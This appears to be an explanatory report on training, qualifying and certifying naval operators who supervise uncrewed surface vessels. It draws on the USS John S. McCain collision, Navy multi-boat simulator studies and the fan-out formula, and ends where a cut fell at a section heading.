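# Training and certifying military operators to supervise autonomous vessels

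## What supervising an uncrewed vessel involves and what a qualification certifies

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship with nobody aboard to steer it. On many of these vessels, software steers for much of the voyage, following a planned route, reading the radar and cameras, and altering course for other traffic. A person ashore or on another ship monitors the software, changes its instructions, and takes the controls when it fails or meets something it cannot handle. Many sources say "unmanned" instead of "uncrewed", and civil shipping has its own term, "maritime autonomous surface ship".

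An operator supervising an uncrewed vessel may have almost nothing to do for hours and then, within minutes, have to handle it in traffic through a screen. Any navy that fields these vessels has to decide what operators must show they can do before a commander leaves them in charge of one.

The US Navy now uses USVs in operations as well as in trials. Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, reported that the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts deployed on 8 October 2026 with a medium USV, the first carrier strike group to do so. The Navy would not name the vessel, but it is probably Seahawk, a prototype by the contractor Leidos. *Unmanned Vessel Deploys with Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) describes a destroyer practising refuelling with Seahawk before the deployment, and a Leidos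 press release, published by Seapower Magazine as *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026), placed Seahawk with the same strike group. Over the summer a Corsair, a smaller USV made by Saronic, rescued a helicopter's pilot and gunner in the Strait of Hormuz, and Altman (2026), in *Navy's Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*, reported in December that a Corsair had rescued an F-16 pilot. At about the same time, the Navy's top admiral conceded that it is still hard to deliver large numbers of USVs across an ocean and sustain them there.

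### From the mission plan to open water

On an ordinary watch, an operator in an operations centre ashore might supervise a medium USV travelling along a coast at night. The Navy planned its first such centre with a fleet crew in San Diego in 2020. USNI News reported that junior officers with surface warfare qualifications and senior enlisted sailors would keep a 24-hour watch over one vessel for some weeks, sitting beside the engineers who wrote the control software.

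Work starts before the vessel moves, with a mission plan that sets the route, the speeds, the areas to avoid, how far the software may act alone, and what the vessel should do on link loss, a break in communication with its operator. The next step is to check the steering, engines, navigation lights, cameras, radar and the link itself. These checks matter more than on a crewed ship because nobody will be aboard to inspect a pump later. Leidos designed Seahawk's machinery to run for months without maintenance or a crew, according to The Maritime Executive, but if something breaks at sea, the operator learns of it only from the data the vessel sends.

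At launch, the operator uses active control, which means steering the vessel or setting its speed directly from a distance. Once the vessel is clear of the harbour, the operator switches to supervisory control, in which the software steers towards goals the operator has set while the operator monitors the vessel and steps in when needed. A change from supervisory to active control is called a takeover, whether the operator planned it or a failure forced it.

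ISO/TS 23860, an international vocabulary for autonomous ships, divides control more finely, into four modes described in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025). Direct control, in which the operator overrides the automation and works the ship's functions, is the same as active control. Supervisory control covers two of the ISO modes, monitoring and tactical control. In monitoring, the operator watches the ship, its software and its surroundings for anything out of the ordinary. In tactical control, the operator changes a route or a speed while the automation continues to steer. Strategic control means giving instructions to a whole fleet, which is more the work of planners than of the person on watch.

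The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, grades the autonomy of whole ships. Its third degree is a remotely controlled ship with no seafarers aboard, and its fourth is a fully autonomous ship. But a vessel can move between the two several times in a night. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* notes that control of autonomous ships in general shifts back and forth during operation, and that these shifts add difficulties. The ship's grade is therefore a poor guide to what its operator must be able to do. Steering a vessel out of harbour and watching it properly for six hours are different skills, so passing a steering test is weak evidence that an operator can keep watch.

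### What the operator lacks

A watchkeeper on a bridge can easily see the horizon, hear a fog signal or a change in the engine note, and feel the deck lean in a turn. Mariners' feel for a vessel under way is called "ship sense", and *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) lists its loss, in particular the loss of motion and of the view outside, among the problems of remote operation.

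The remote operator has only the information that the sensors collect and the link transmits. Cameras cover certain arcs at a certain resolution, and the operator can hear the vessel's surroundings only if it has microphones. The picture may also be out of date. A vessel making 20 knots covers about ten metres a second, so a five-second delay puts it some fifty metres ahead of where the screen shows it. Neurohr and colleagues identify hazards of remote centres including displays that don't adequately warn operators when information is out of date, dead zones in radio coverage, and deliberate jamming.

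*Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* reports that research on control centres has treated the operator's awareness as a design problem in its own right, rather than treating the centre as a ship's bridge on land.

### Situation awareness and workload

The usual account of situation awareness comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026), a review of 51 publications, sets out her three levels: perception of what is around the vessel (Level 1), comprehension of what it means (Level 2) and projection of what will happen next (Level 3). There have been clear failures at each level on crewed vessels.

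Shortly after one in the morning on 1 September 2024, a recreational boat collided with a personal watercraft in a fjord at Stavanger, killing the two boys on the watercraft, aged 15 and 16. The boat's skipper did not detect the watercraft, which is a failure at Level 1. There was no moon and the watercraft showed no lights, which the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on collision between a recreational craft and a personal watercraft* (2025) gives as the main reason.

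In 2018 the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with the tanker Sola TS. The frigate's bridge team could see the tanker's lights but took them for a stationary object. According to gCaptain's *KNM Helge Ingstad sinking*, the lights barely moved relative to the frigate while the tanker turned north after leaving its quay, and the tanker's bright deck lights hid the navigation lights that would have shown it was under way. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (2019) found that the team, convinced the object was stationary, made little use of radar or of AIS, the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity and position. The team's perception was incomplete, but its main error was in comprehension, at Level 2.

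The Level 3 failure came minutes later on the same bridge. At about four o'clock the crew replied that they could not turn to starboard because they expected to run straight into the lit object. Their prediction was wrong because they had misunderstood the situation.

Errors of perception (Level 1) may be the most common. Sandhåland, Oltedal and Eid (2015) studied 23 collisions between offshore installations and the vessels that serve them, and found that bridge crews had lost situation awareness before 18 of them. In 13 of those 18, the crew had failed to perceive the situation correctly. This is a small sample from crewed bridges, so the proportions may not carry over to control rooms. Still, remote work impairs perception more than it does the other levels. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) argues that distance weakens the signals an operator would get by sight, hearing and touch,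 and that this may then impair comprehension and projection.

Workload is the demand a task places on the operator's limited attention and time. It directly affects awareness. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) identifies attention and working memory as the critical limits on taking in and interpreting information. Operators miss things when their workload is too high, but too little work can also harm performance, because people who watch an uneventful screen for hours get bored and stop watching carefully.

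Sources disagree about whether automation improves or reduces an operator's awareness. *The Evaluation for Usability Methods of Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025) recommends reducing manual intervention to lower workload and improve awareness. A USV operator has to combine data about the surroundings, predict how the water will affect the hull and anticipate what the software will do, and inexperience often limits all three. Josten concludes from research on automation that operators who come to rely on it grow complacent and process less of the raw information, which reduces their awareness. Both positions can be right, depending on how busy the operator is. An operator with six contacts on the screen needs the help, but the same help may leave an operator who has had no contacts for three hours with nothing to hold their attention. The experiments on supervising several boats measure these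 effects and are relevant to fan-out, the number of vessels one operator can supervise without neglecting any.

### A contact on a crossing course

Suppose that three hours into a watch, an operator sees a red light at the right-hand edge of the USV's forward camera feed. Ships carry a red light on their port side, so another vessel is crossing from right to left, and the USV must give way under the international collision regulations (COLREGs). The light grows brighter but stays on the same compass bearing, which is enough to establish a risk of collision under Rule 7. If the ship is four nautical miles away and the two are closing at 20 knots, they will collide in twelve minutes unless one of them changes course or speed.

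Whether the operator sees the light in time depends on the lookout. Rule 5 in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* requires every vessel to "at all times maintain a proper look-out by sight and hearing". The vessel must also use "all available means appropriate in the prevailing circumstances and conditions" to make "a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision".

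That wording does not depend on having a crew. US law applies the regulations at sea to "all vessels, public and private", including naval ones, and U.S. Coast Guard guidance says the lookout duty covers "unmanned crafts". Rule 1 lets a government relax the details of lights, shapes and sound signals for a vessel of special construction, but it has no such exception for the lookout. Liability also remains when no one is aboard, because Rule 2 says that the regulations do not excuse the vessel or its owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglect. With no master or crew aboard, the duty has to fall on people elsewhere, namely the Navy and whoever it has put on watch.

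In practice, someone has to make sure that the vessel keeps a continuous lookout by sight and hearing, supplemented by radar and other aids. Radar alone is not enough, because the U.S. Coast Guard describes it as secondary to sight and hearing, and Rule 7 forbids assumptions from "scanty radar information". The Coast Guard guidance also emphasizes performing the lookout rather than who performs it, which perhaps leaves some room for machines. The section on international rules discusses whether remote watching satisfies Rule 5.

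On this night the software has detected the ship. It turns the vessel five degrees to starboard, waits, and turns it another five. Under Rule 8, a vessel should avoid small successive turns like these and instead alter course in ample time and by enough for the other vessel to notice. The operator decides to take over.

Steering is only one part of a good takeover. The operator must first notice that something is wrong, work out what the software is already doing about it, and confirm that control has passed to their console. They then command the manoeuvre, in this case a broad turn to starboard and a cut in speed to pass behind the other ship, and check that the vessel carries it out. *Foundation models on the bridge*, which describes a system for alerting remote operators to hazards, lists debriefing questions in much the same order. The questions cover whether operators understood the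 anomaly, understood what the autonomy did, and felt they had enough information to take control.

Supervisors can intervene too rarely or too often. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* uses the terms of signal detection theory to describe an operator's trust in automation. For someone supervising a vessel, a necessary takeover is a hit, and leaving competent software alone is a correct rejection. Failing to step in when the software fails is a miss. Taking over from software that is coping is a false alarm, which is risky because it puts a person with a delayed picture and no feel for the ship in charge of a manoeuvre already under way. An examiner who tests only emergencies will not identify candidates who take over too readily.

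### Handover and recovery

Once the other ship is past and clear, the operator returns the vessel to supervisory control. An hour later the watch changes. The relief needs to know where the vessel is, what traffic surrounds it, which mode it is in, what the last operator told it to do, which alarms are sounding and which sensors have been unreliable. The relief cannot step outside and compare that account with the sea. The bridge watch on Helge Ingstad had also just changed when the crew misread the tanker's lights, newsinenglish.no reported.

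People on watch at the same time can also fail to share their understanding of the situation. Josten cites the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS Fitzgerald with the merchant ship ACX Crystal, where poor communication between the bridge and the ship's combat information centre contributed to a failure to give way. A USV may have its operator in one place, its mission commander in another and a refuelling ship alongside, so there are at least as many points where communication can fail.

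During recovery, the vessel returns to waters with piers and small craft, where automation tends to reach its limits. The operator therefore resumes active control, as at the start of the watch. In Neurohr and colleagues' worked example, an automated ship approaches a berth in an awkward harbour, and the operator ashore either adjusts the automation's plan or takes direct control of individual functions. The operator can prepare for this takeover because it is scheduled, unlike the one at sea.

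### Qualification, certification and currency

A qualification certifies that a person has shown the knowledge and skill needed for a given watch or system. Captain Hank Adams, the squadron's commodore, told USNI News that his staff had designed a job qualification requirement for the San Diego centre because they needed some training standard to start from, and that he had signed new standing orders for the watch. His officers already had training in the COLREGs and ship-handling, and the trial was partly meant to find out what else they needed. The Navy has since created an enlisted rating for such work, Robotics Warfare Specialist.

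Certification is a formal statement by an authority that a person, unit or system meets a set standard. Certifying a unit means judging whether the team, with its equipment and procedures, has enough qualified people to fill every watch and can hand over, communicate and deal with a lost link together. A fully staffed unit can fail even if every member is individually qualified. Certifying a vessel's autonomy means judging the machine, including how well it detects traffic, whether it follows the COLREGs and what it does when the link drops.

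Civil practice separates these more visibly. DNV, a classification society (a body that sets technical standards for ships and checks that they are met), has one standard for the competence of remote operators and a separate set of class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships. Neurohr and colleagues want to certify the control centre and the ship as a pair, for a stated use such as entering port. They argue that hazards arise in the communications, the displays and controls, and the operator, and also when each part works as designed but the design is inadequate. Qualifying the operator addresses only some of these hazards. Training cannot make up for a display that shows old data as new, and an operator may be unable to take over even when the software is certified.

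The last element is currency, which means having practised a skill recently enough for a qualification to remain valid. It is unusually important in supervisory work because operators do less as the software gets better at steering. Josten warns that relying on automation can erode skills over time, so that people struggle to regain manual control in the rare and unpredictable moments when they must. An operator could log two hundred hours on watch in a year and spend two of them steering. Hours on watch would then be a poor measure of currency in takeover, and a rule that counted them would let people stay qualified even if they had not handled the vessel in traffic for months.

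## USS John S. McCain, 2017: sailors unprepared for a transfer of control

Early on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned across the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The McCain had fourteen people on its bridge, and its steering worked. But while moving control of the engines from one console to another, the sailors had also moved control of the steering, and they could not work out which console had it.

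### An order to split the controls

A year earlier, the Navy had replaced the McCain's traditional steering controls with touchscreens, part of Northrop Grumman's Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS). The system would let as few as three sailors run a destroyer's bridge. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, found that the system issued alerts on 63 occasions in August 2017. Most of the alerts concerned the steering, and the crew resolved most of them quickly. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, came to distrust the system, and technicians were waiting in Singapore to check it.

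In the system's normal, computer-assisted mode, steering passes between consoles only when sailors at both press a button. In backup manual mode, a sailor at any console can take the steering without action at the other. The mode was designed this way so that sailors elsewhere can steer if an attack destroys the bridge. Sanchez preferred backup manual because he thought it gave him more direct control, and other captains had told him they preferred it too. He ordered it at 4:36, as the ship neared the strait.

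The U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) gives an almost second-by-second timeline of what followed. At 5:19 Sanchez saw the helmsman struggling to hold his course against a current while also adjusting the throttles. Sanchez told him to keep steering and let the lee helmsman, at the next console, take the throttles. Nobody had mentioned splitting the controls at the navigation briefing the day before. The helmsman, who had joined the Navy in February, remembered doing it only once or twice.

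At 5:20:39 the steering also moved to the lee helm. The sailors involved said they had been transferring only thrust, and investigators never established who had done what. The NTSB thought it likely that someone at the lee helm had taken the steering unilaterally, as backup manual mode allowed. The rudder then moved to the centre, and because the helmsman had been holding up to four degrees of right rudder against the current, the ship began to drift left. He tried the wheel, got no response and reported a loss of steering. By 5:21 the tanker was about 580 yards off the port bow, heading the same way at half the McCain's speed.

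Each console showed which station controlled the steering, but only in a small box of green text, slightly larger than ordinary type in a word processor. Neither sailor realised that the lee helm had control.

The transfer of thrust also went wrong. The boatswain's mate, who supervised both consoles, had to transfer the two propeller shafts one at a time from a drop-down menu. The helmsman's report interrupted him after he had transferred the port shaft, and the starboard shaft did not follow until 5:22:04. During the transfer, the throttles became unlinked, or "unganged", so moving one no longer moved both. When Sanchez ordered 10 knots, the lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft, and the starboard shaft stayed at the setting for 20. More thrust on the right side turns a ship left, and over the next 80 seconds the McCain's rate of turn roughly doubled.

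The officers could see that the rudder was at zero but did not understand why the ship was turning. At 5:22:45 the executive officer noticed that the ship was also slowing less than it should. Sanchez ordered 5 knots, which slowed the port shaft further and worsened the imbalance between the shafts. Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a digest of the official reports, notes that NTSB investigators who visited a similar destroyer could see the shaft speed displays from almost anywhere on the bridge. On the McCain, nobody matched the throttles until 5:23:24.

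### Three minutes to recover

The crew had three minutes and nineteen seconds between the transfer of steering and the impact. The first step in the ship's procedure for a loss of steering was to return steering to the helmsman by pressing an emergency button on the helm console. The NTSB concluded, in findings reprinted by PassageMaker, that doing so would have restored control and probably prevented the collision.

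The helmsman thought the button would send the steering to the stern. The officer of the deck, who was responsible for safe navigation, skipped the step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. In fact, the lee helm had taken the steering in computer-assisted mode.

The bridge ordered sailors to After Steering, a backup station in the stern. They took control at 5:23:01. Fifteen seconds later, steering returned to the bridge because a sailor on the bridge had pressed the helm's button, believing this would send control aft. After Steering regained control at 5:23:27. During these exchanges, the helmsman in the stern took control without looking at the rudder order on his console, which was 33 degrees left. Right rudder checked the swing at about 5:23:44, when the ship was more than 50 degrees off course. The tanker struck fourteen seconds later. According to the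 Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*, an account of the NTSB report, the watch could still have avoided the tanker half a minute before impact.

The usual term for what happened is mode confusion, in which an operator believes a system is in one mode when it is in another. An action that would be right in the assumed mode then does something else, or nothing. The McCain's crew were wrong about which console had the steering, whether the throttles were linked and whether the system was in backup manual mode. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* used a 3D replica of the consoles and found that the steering and throttle settings were easy to miss on the screen.

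Mode confusion is dangerous partly because it looks like a breakdown. A helmsman whose wheel does nothing has good reason to report a steering failure, and everyone who hears him starts looking for a fault. On the John S. McCain, the many earlier steering alarms made a fault easier to believe in.

### What the watchstanders had learned

The helmsman and lee helmsman were both formally qualified. To qualify for a watch, a Navy sailor completes a list of tasks, each signed off by someone already qualified. Ships may adapt the list, and the McCain's version, Soule notes, did not require sailors to show they could transfer steering or engine control between bridge stations. The helmsman needed that procedure seven weeks after he qualified.

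His instructors knew little more about the console. The chief petty officer who taught junior sailors to use it told a court-martial that he had received between 30 minutes and an hour of training on it. The U.S. Navy found that the senior officer responsible for training standards did not understand the transfer procedure either. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to shift steering between bridge stations, and the technical manual did not explain how to gang the throttles or what the "ganged" indicator meant. The Navy acknowledged in *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017) that nobody on the bridge, including Sanchez, had proper training on the console for a steering emergency.

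Three of the people on watch were sailors the Navy had lent to the McCain from the cruiser USS Antietam, which was under repair after running aground in January 2017. The watch list showed them as qualified. But the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review* (2017), a wider inquiry into that year's accidents, found that two of them, the boatswain's mate and the junior officer of the deck, had qualification dates that matched the day they reported aboard and had done nothing to requalify. The third, the lee helmsman, had qualified within a few weeks of arriving.

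The Antietam did not have the IBNS. The chief petty officer admitted clearing the Antietam's sailors without proper training because they had already qualified on a different control system and the McCain was busy.

### Training, procedures and design

The Navy and the NTSB drew different conclusions from these facts. The Navy put much of the responsibility on Sanchez's judgment. He had decided, against advice, to let the crew rest and wait until 6:00 to call up the Sea and Anchor Detail, a larger team with specialist ship-handling qualifications. The Navy charged him with homicide but later dropped that charge, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

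The NTSB gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also concluded that the touchscreens' design made the operators' errors more likely, and that the watch, especially the lee helmsman, was acutely fatigued. The fourteen people on the bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24.

A drill in using the emergency button would take minutes, and the NTSB thought the button alone could have saved the ship, so ProPublica's reporters probably went too far in wondering whether any amount of training could have been adequate for such a design. But Miller and colleagues found that many sailors on the McCain shared the helmsman's false belief about the button, so the problem went beyond one person's carelessness. A navy also has to repeat the training for every new sailor, whereas it can fix a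 confusing display once.

### Expired certifications and waivers

The McCain's unit certifications were also deficient. A Navy ship's crew must hold current certifications in areas such as seamanship and air warfare. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), testimony to the Senate, presents figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By June 2017, 37 percent of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired, up from 7 percent in January 2015. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months.

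CNN (2017) reported that the GAO's analysis showed lapsed seamanship certifications on eight of the eleven ships. According to USNI News (2019), Senator John McCain told a 2017 hearing that USS John S. McCain's certifications had expired in six of ten key areas and USS Fitzgerald's in all ten. The Fitzgerald had hit the ACX Crystal two months before the McCain's collision.

Cruisers and destroyers based in the United States were scheduled to spend 26 percent of their time training. Those based in Japan had no scheduled training time, so their crews trained when they could, between or during missions. A waiver called a risk assessment management plan, or RAMP, let ships sail despite missed training. Commanders were supposed to use these waivers temporarily, but Defense News' *US Navy worked around its own standards to keep ships underway* reported that 7th Fleet, which is based in Japan, had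 used them routinely and increasingly often over two years.

Senior officers had also mistaken constant activity for skill. In remarks quoted by Federal News Network, Admiral Bill Moran, then the Navy's second-ranking officer, said he had assumed for many years that the force in Japan was the most proficient because it was always operating. He called that "the wrong assumption."

Valid certifications might not have prevented the McCain collision. The ship's qualification list did not include transferring control, and a crew might well have renewed its seamanship certification without an assessor noticing the gap.

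### What the Navy changed

The Navy cancelled every RAMP in October 2017. A four-star fleet commander must now be notified of any ship operating outside the surface force's rules, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later 2019* (2019). The Comprehensive Review had called for standard assessments of officers' ship-handling throughout their careers, and for team certifications that include emergencies. The Navy then introduced competency checks for officers of the deck in February 2018 and a new qualification instruction for surface warfare officers that July, according to its *Surface Force Readiness Reforms*.

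The Navy kept the IBNS, but sent every destroyer a warning about inadvertent transfers of control. It told captains to split steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the system, as Sanchez had done. Sanchez's mistake was to order the split without rehearsal and close to other ships. From autumn 2018, captains had to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) went further and recommended that watchstanders demonstrate proficiency in these transfers.

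In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would start replacing the touchscreen controls with mechanical ones the following summer, according to Professional Mariner. Miller and colleagues reported a plan to fit 32 existing destroyers with physical throttles and simpler touchscreens over seven years.

How much of this has lasted is disputed. The Navy marked all 112 of the Comprehensive Review's recommended actions as complete within two or three years, according to CIMSEC's *We Are At Risk of Forgetting the Lessons of the 2017 Collisions* (2025), an article from a naval policy centre. The article argues that a series of Class A mishaps, the Navy's most serious category, now casts doubt on the result. The number of completed actions does not measure whether watchstanders handle ships any better.

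### What carries over to uncrewed vessels

Of the problems on the McCain, control transfer applies most directly to USVs. A destroyer's crew may rarely split the helm, but a USV changes between active and supervisory control on every voyage and may pass between operators on different ships or ashore. When commands have no effect, a USV operator also has more possible causes to consider than the McCain's helmsman did. Another station may have control, the software may be in a mode that does not accept the command, or the link may have failed. Commands can also take effect when nobody intends them, as an engine command did in a Navy test off California in June 2025.

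USV designers face the same trade-off that produced backup manual mode. If a second station can take control of a vessel without confirmation from the first, it can recover the vessel when the first loses its link, but it can also take control by accident. If both stations must confirm, a station that doesn't respond can block the transfer. Either rule can work if operators know which one applies at that moment and can see who has control.

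The loan of the Antietam's sailors is a warning for any navy that buys USVs from several makers. A sailor who has qualified on Leidos's Seahawk has not shown competence on Saronic's Corsair, and a software update that changes the Seahawk's controls could make even that qualification out of date. The Navy therefore needs to specify which system each of its current USV operator qualifications covers and when a change to that system requires a new test.

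The case is much weaker evidence about supervisory control. The McCain's crew were steering by hand in heavy traffic with their captain beside them, so they were not bored or slow to return to a task that software had been doing. Unlike a USV operator, they could also look out of the windows and send people to the stern to steer.

An examiner could recreate the McCain's central problem in a simulator by moving control to a second console without telling the candidate. The examiner would record how long the candidate takes to find which console has control, and whether they start repairing a fault that does not exist.

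## Experiments on workload and awareness when one person supervises several boats

Assigning one operator to each USV moves watchkeepers off the boat but does not reduce the number needed, so planners would like one person to supervise several boats. The helmsman of the John S. McCain could not keep track of who was controlling a single ship. An operator with several boats must also notice which one is in trouble and leave the others unattended while dealing with it.

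### One boat and two in a Navy simulator

Between 2007 and 2012, the Navy studied workload and awareness when one person supervises several boats. At the time, it expected to run USVs from the Littoral Combat Ship, a warship with a small crew. *Unmanned Surface Vehicle Human-Computer Interface for Amphibious Operations* (Osga, McWilliams and colleagues, 2013, Navy Technical Report No. 2022) describes tests of whether one sailor could operate two boats at once. The researchers started with the Navy's existing control software and then tried versions they had redesigned.

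Thirty-two enlisted sailors took part, most of them sonar technicians and minemen from detachments due to operate USVs. Twenty had driven a USV before, but only four in the previous six months. After about half an hour of training, each sailor took one or two simulated boats from the ship to a mission area in the Aegean, while a researcher played the mission supervisor. The sailors had to set courses, report waypoints and other vessels, report engine alarms within ten seconds, and steer clear of traffic that included sailing boats and a boat approaching head-on. In the two-boat missions, one boat had no working radar, and the sailors were warned in their briefing to watch its cameras closely.

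The researchers scored each response as right or wrong against a script, and inferred workload and awareness from the scores. With the existing software, sailors supervising one boat responded correctly 86 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for sailors supervising two. Correct responses fell from 83 to 50 percent for collision threats and from 58 to 33 percent for alarms, although another passage of the same document gives 38.

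The screen layout caused part of the trouble. A sailor who saw a boat ahead on the video had to look at a different screen, click through several menus, and look back to check that the USV was turning. The redesign joined the forward cameras into one view, like a windscreen, put it on the main screen, and let the sailor steer with a game controller without looking away. Sailors supervising two boats then correctly handled 84 percent of collision threats and about two-thirds of alarms. Adding spoken alerts raised the alarm score to 95 percent. Overall accuracy reached 89 percent, slightly better than other sailors had achieved with one boat and the old software.

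The spoken alerts did not help sailors avoid collisions. The software could announce an overheating engine because a sensor had detected it, but nothing in the simulation detected obstacles missing from the radar. Using the final version, sailors avoided every vessel that appeared on both radar and video, but failed to avoid half of those that appeared only on video. Many stopped watching the forward view for long periods while they dealt with an alarm. Two saw the other vessel on video but did nothing, because it was not on the radar and they were unsure that it was a threat. The COLREGs, by contrast, treat radar as a supplement to visual lookout.

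Osga and colleagues concluded that one person could not safely operate two boats with the old software. They thought that even with the new version, safe transit through cluttered water might require better sensors on the boats and a system that detects obstacles and warns of them. Without such equipment, a supervisor could slow the mission down, have the boat with working radar lead the other, or hold one boat in place so that the operator had to handle only one at a time.

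These percentages are less reliable than the statistical tests suggest. Each condition had only four to ten sailors, and the tests treated every response as a separate trial although each sailor gave 30 or more. The fall from 86 to 65 percent comes from comparing four sailors with six. The difficulty with vessels missing from the radar is harder to dismiss, since it appeared with both the old and the new software. With the old software, sailors with two boats were five times as likely to hit a vessel missing from the radar as one shown on it, and with the new software they were twice as likely.

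Most sailors needed about 15 minutes of training to perform acceptably with the new controls, well under the project's two-hour target. But some of them apparently did not learn in that time when to trust a camera over a radar.

### How many boats: the fan-out formula

Researchers in human-robot interaction estimate fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vessel can run acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long the operator needs, on each visit, to get the vessel ready to run alone again. While one boat runs alone, the operator can visit others, and the number of visits that fit is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding back the first boat gives the formula:

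fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If each boat can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can visit five others while the first runs alone. The fan-out is therefore six, and the six visits fill the whole 12-minute round.

If each visit also includes three minutes of waiting, during which the operator is occupied but cannot yet help, the visit takes five minutes and the fan-out falls to three. A slow link may delay an image, or the operator may have to work out what the boat has been doing since the last visit. Dense traffic reduces the fan-out further, because a boat that meets other vessels every few minutes cannot run alone for ten minutes.

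| Conditions | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 10 min | 2 min | none | 6 |
| Open water, slow to re-engage | 10 min | 2 min | 3 min | 3 |
| Dense traffic | 2 min | 2 min | none | 2 |
| Dense traffic, slow to re-engage | 2 min | 2 min | 3 min | 1.4, so one boat |

A better interface helps most in open water, where the boats need it least. By this calculation, removing the three-minute wait doubles the fan-out there, from three boats to six, but adds only one boat in dense traffic. To supervise more boats near a harbour, a navy has to lengthen the neglect time with better sensors and collision avoidance. Osga and colleagues reached much the same view using their simulator.

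The formula's assumptions often fail at sea. It assumes that the boats are alike and their needs are regular, so that the operator can attend to them in turn. It leaves out the time needed to switch between boats unless someone adds it as waiting time, and it assumes the operator spends the whole watch on the boats, with no time for talking to a mission commander. It also assumes the operator knows when each boat's neglect time is about to run out.

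Suppose that six boats, the number the formula allows, each still need the operator for 2 minutes in every 12, but at random moments instead of in turn. Two or more boats will then need the operator at the same time for about 26 percent of the watch, compared with about 7 percent for three boats. Conflicts are more common when boats travel together, because they meet the same fishing fleet or bad weather at the same time and can lose communications together, as about two dozen Navy boats did in a 2025 test off California.

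Neglect time is also an average over situations that vary widely. A boat may run safely alone for an hour and then come upon an unlit dinghy with twenty seconds to avoid it. If the software does not detect the dinghy, the operator gets no sign that the boat now needs attention. Fan-out is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as the number of boats to assign each operator on the watch bill.

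Proposals for civil ships have gone well beyond what operators have done so far. The European research project MUNIN suggested six ships per operator, according to *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019). The operator would monitor each ship closely for five minutes and then watch all six passively for thirty, so each ship would get about five minutes of close attention an hour. Arholm notes that the project did not explain how it chose or tested the number, and marked its results as inconclusive.

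The Norwegian operator Massterly has moved more slowly. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, it received approval in July 2025 to run one vessel from shore and in October to run two per operator, then began a three-vessel trial in February 2026. During the first shift, all three vessels had bridge teams aboard who could catch anything the operator missed.

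### How researchers measure awareness and workload

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what an operator knows in the most direct way, by stopping the simulation and asking. The experimenter freezes the exercise at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens, and asks questions about perception, comprehension and projection, Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. For someone supervising USVs, a perception question might be "Where is the vessel nearest the second boat?" A comprehension question might be "Which boat has to give way?", and a projection question "Which boat will need help first?" The experimenter scores the share of correct answers at each level against the simulator's record, then restarts the exercise.

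SAGAT can reveal when an operator is confident but wrong. But it tests memory as well as awareness, because operators must answer without seeing the display. The questions can also affect what operators do next, since someone who has just failed a question about the second boat will probably look at that boat more often. The method also requires freezing the scenario, which is impossible at sea. Experimenters can repeat the questions to follow changes over time. Gregor (2023) asked 39 people three sets of questions in each run as they monitored a simulated container ship in the Arctic, to track their awareness and their trust in the ship.

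An easier alternative is to ask operators to rate themselves. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rate the demands on their attention (D), the attention they had available (S) and their understanding of the situation (U). The score is U − (D − S). An operator who never saw a dinghy won't know to lower their rating for missing it. The formula also subtracts demand, which is close to what most people mean by workload, so when a study finds that SART awareness falls as workload rises, some of that relationship comes from the formula itself.

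Researchers commonly measure workload with two rating scales. NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) combines operators' ratings of mental, physical and time demand, effort, frustration and their own performance. The Bedford scale rates workload from 1 to 10 based on how much spare capacity the operator has left, and a 10 means the operator had to abandon the task. Researchers can also record heart rate, skin conductance or eye movements. These measurements don't interrupt the work, but researchers can't tell from a raised heart rate which boat caused it.

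The choice of measure can change the conclusion about awareness. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drone fleets of three sizes, used SAGAT, SART and the Bedford workload scale. As the fleet grew, average Bedford workload rose from 4.17 to 5.83 to 6.33, and self-rated awareness (SART) fell. SAGAT, which tests what people know about the situation, produced scores for mission progress that did not decline steadily. A qualification that relied on only one of these awareness measures could pass or fail the wrong people.

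### More boats and less time

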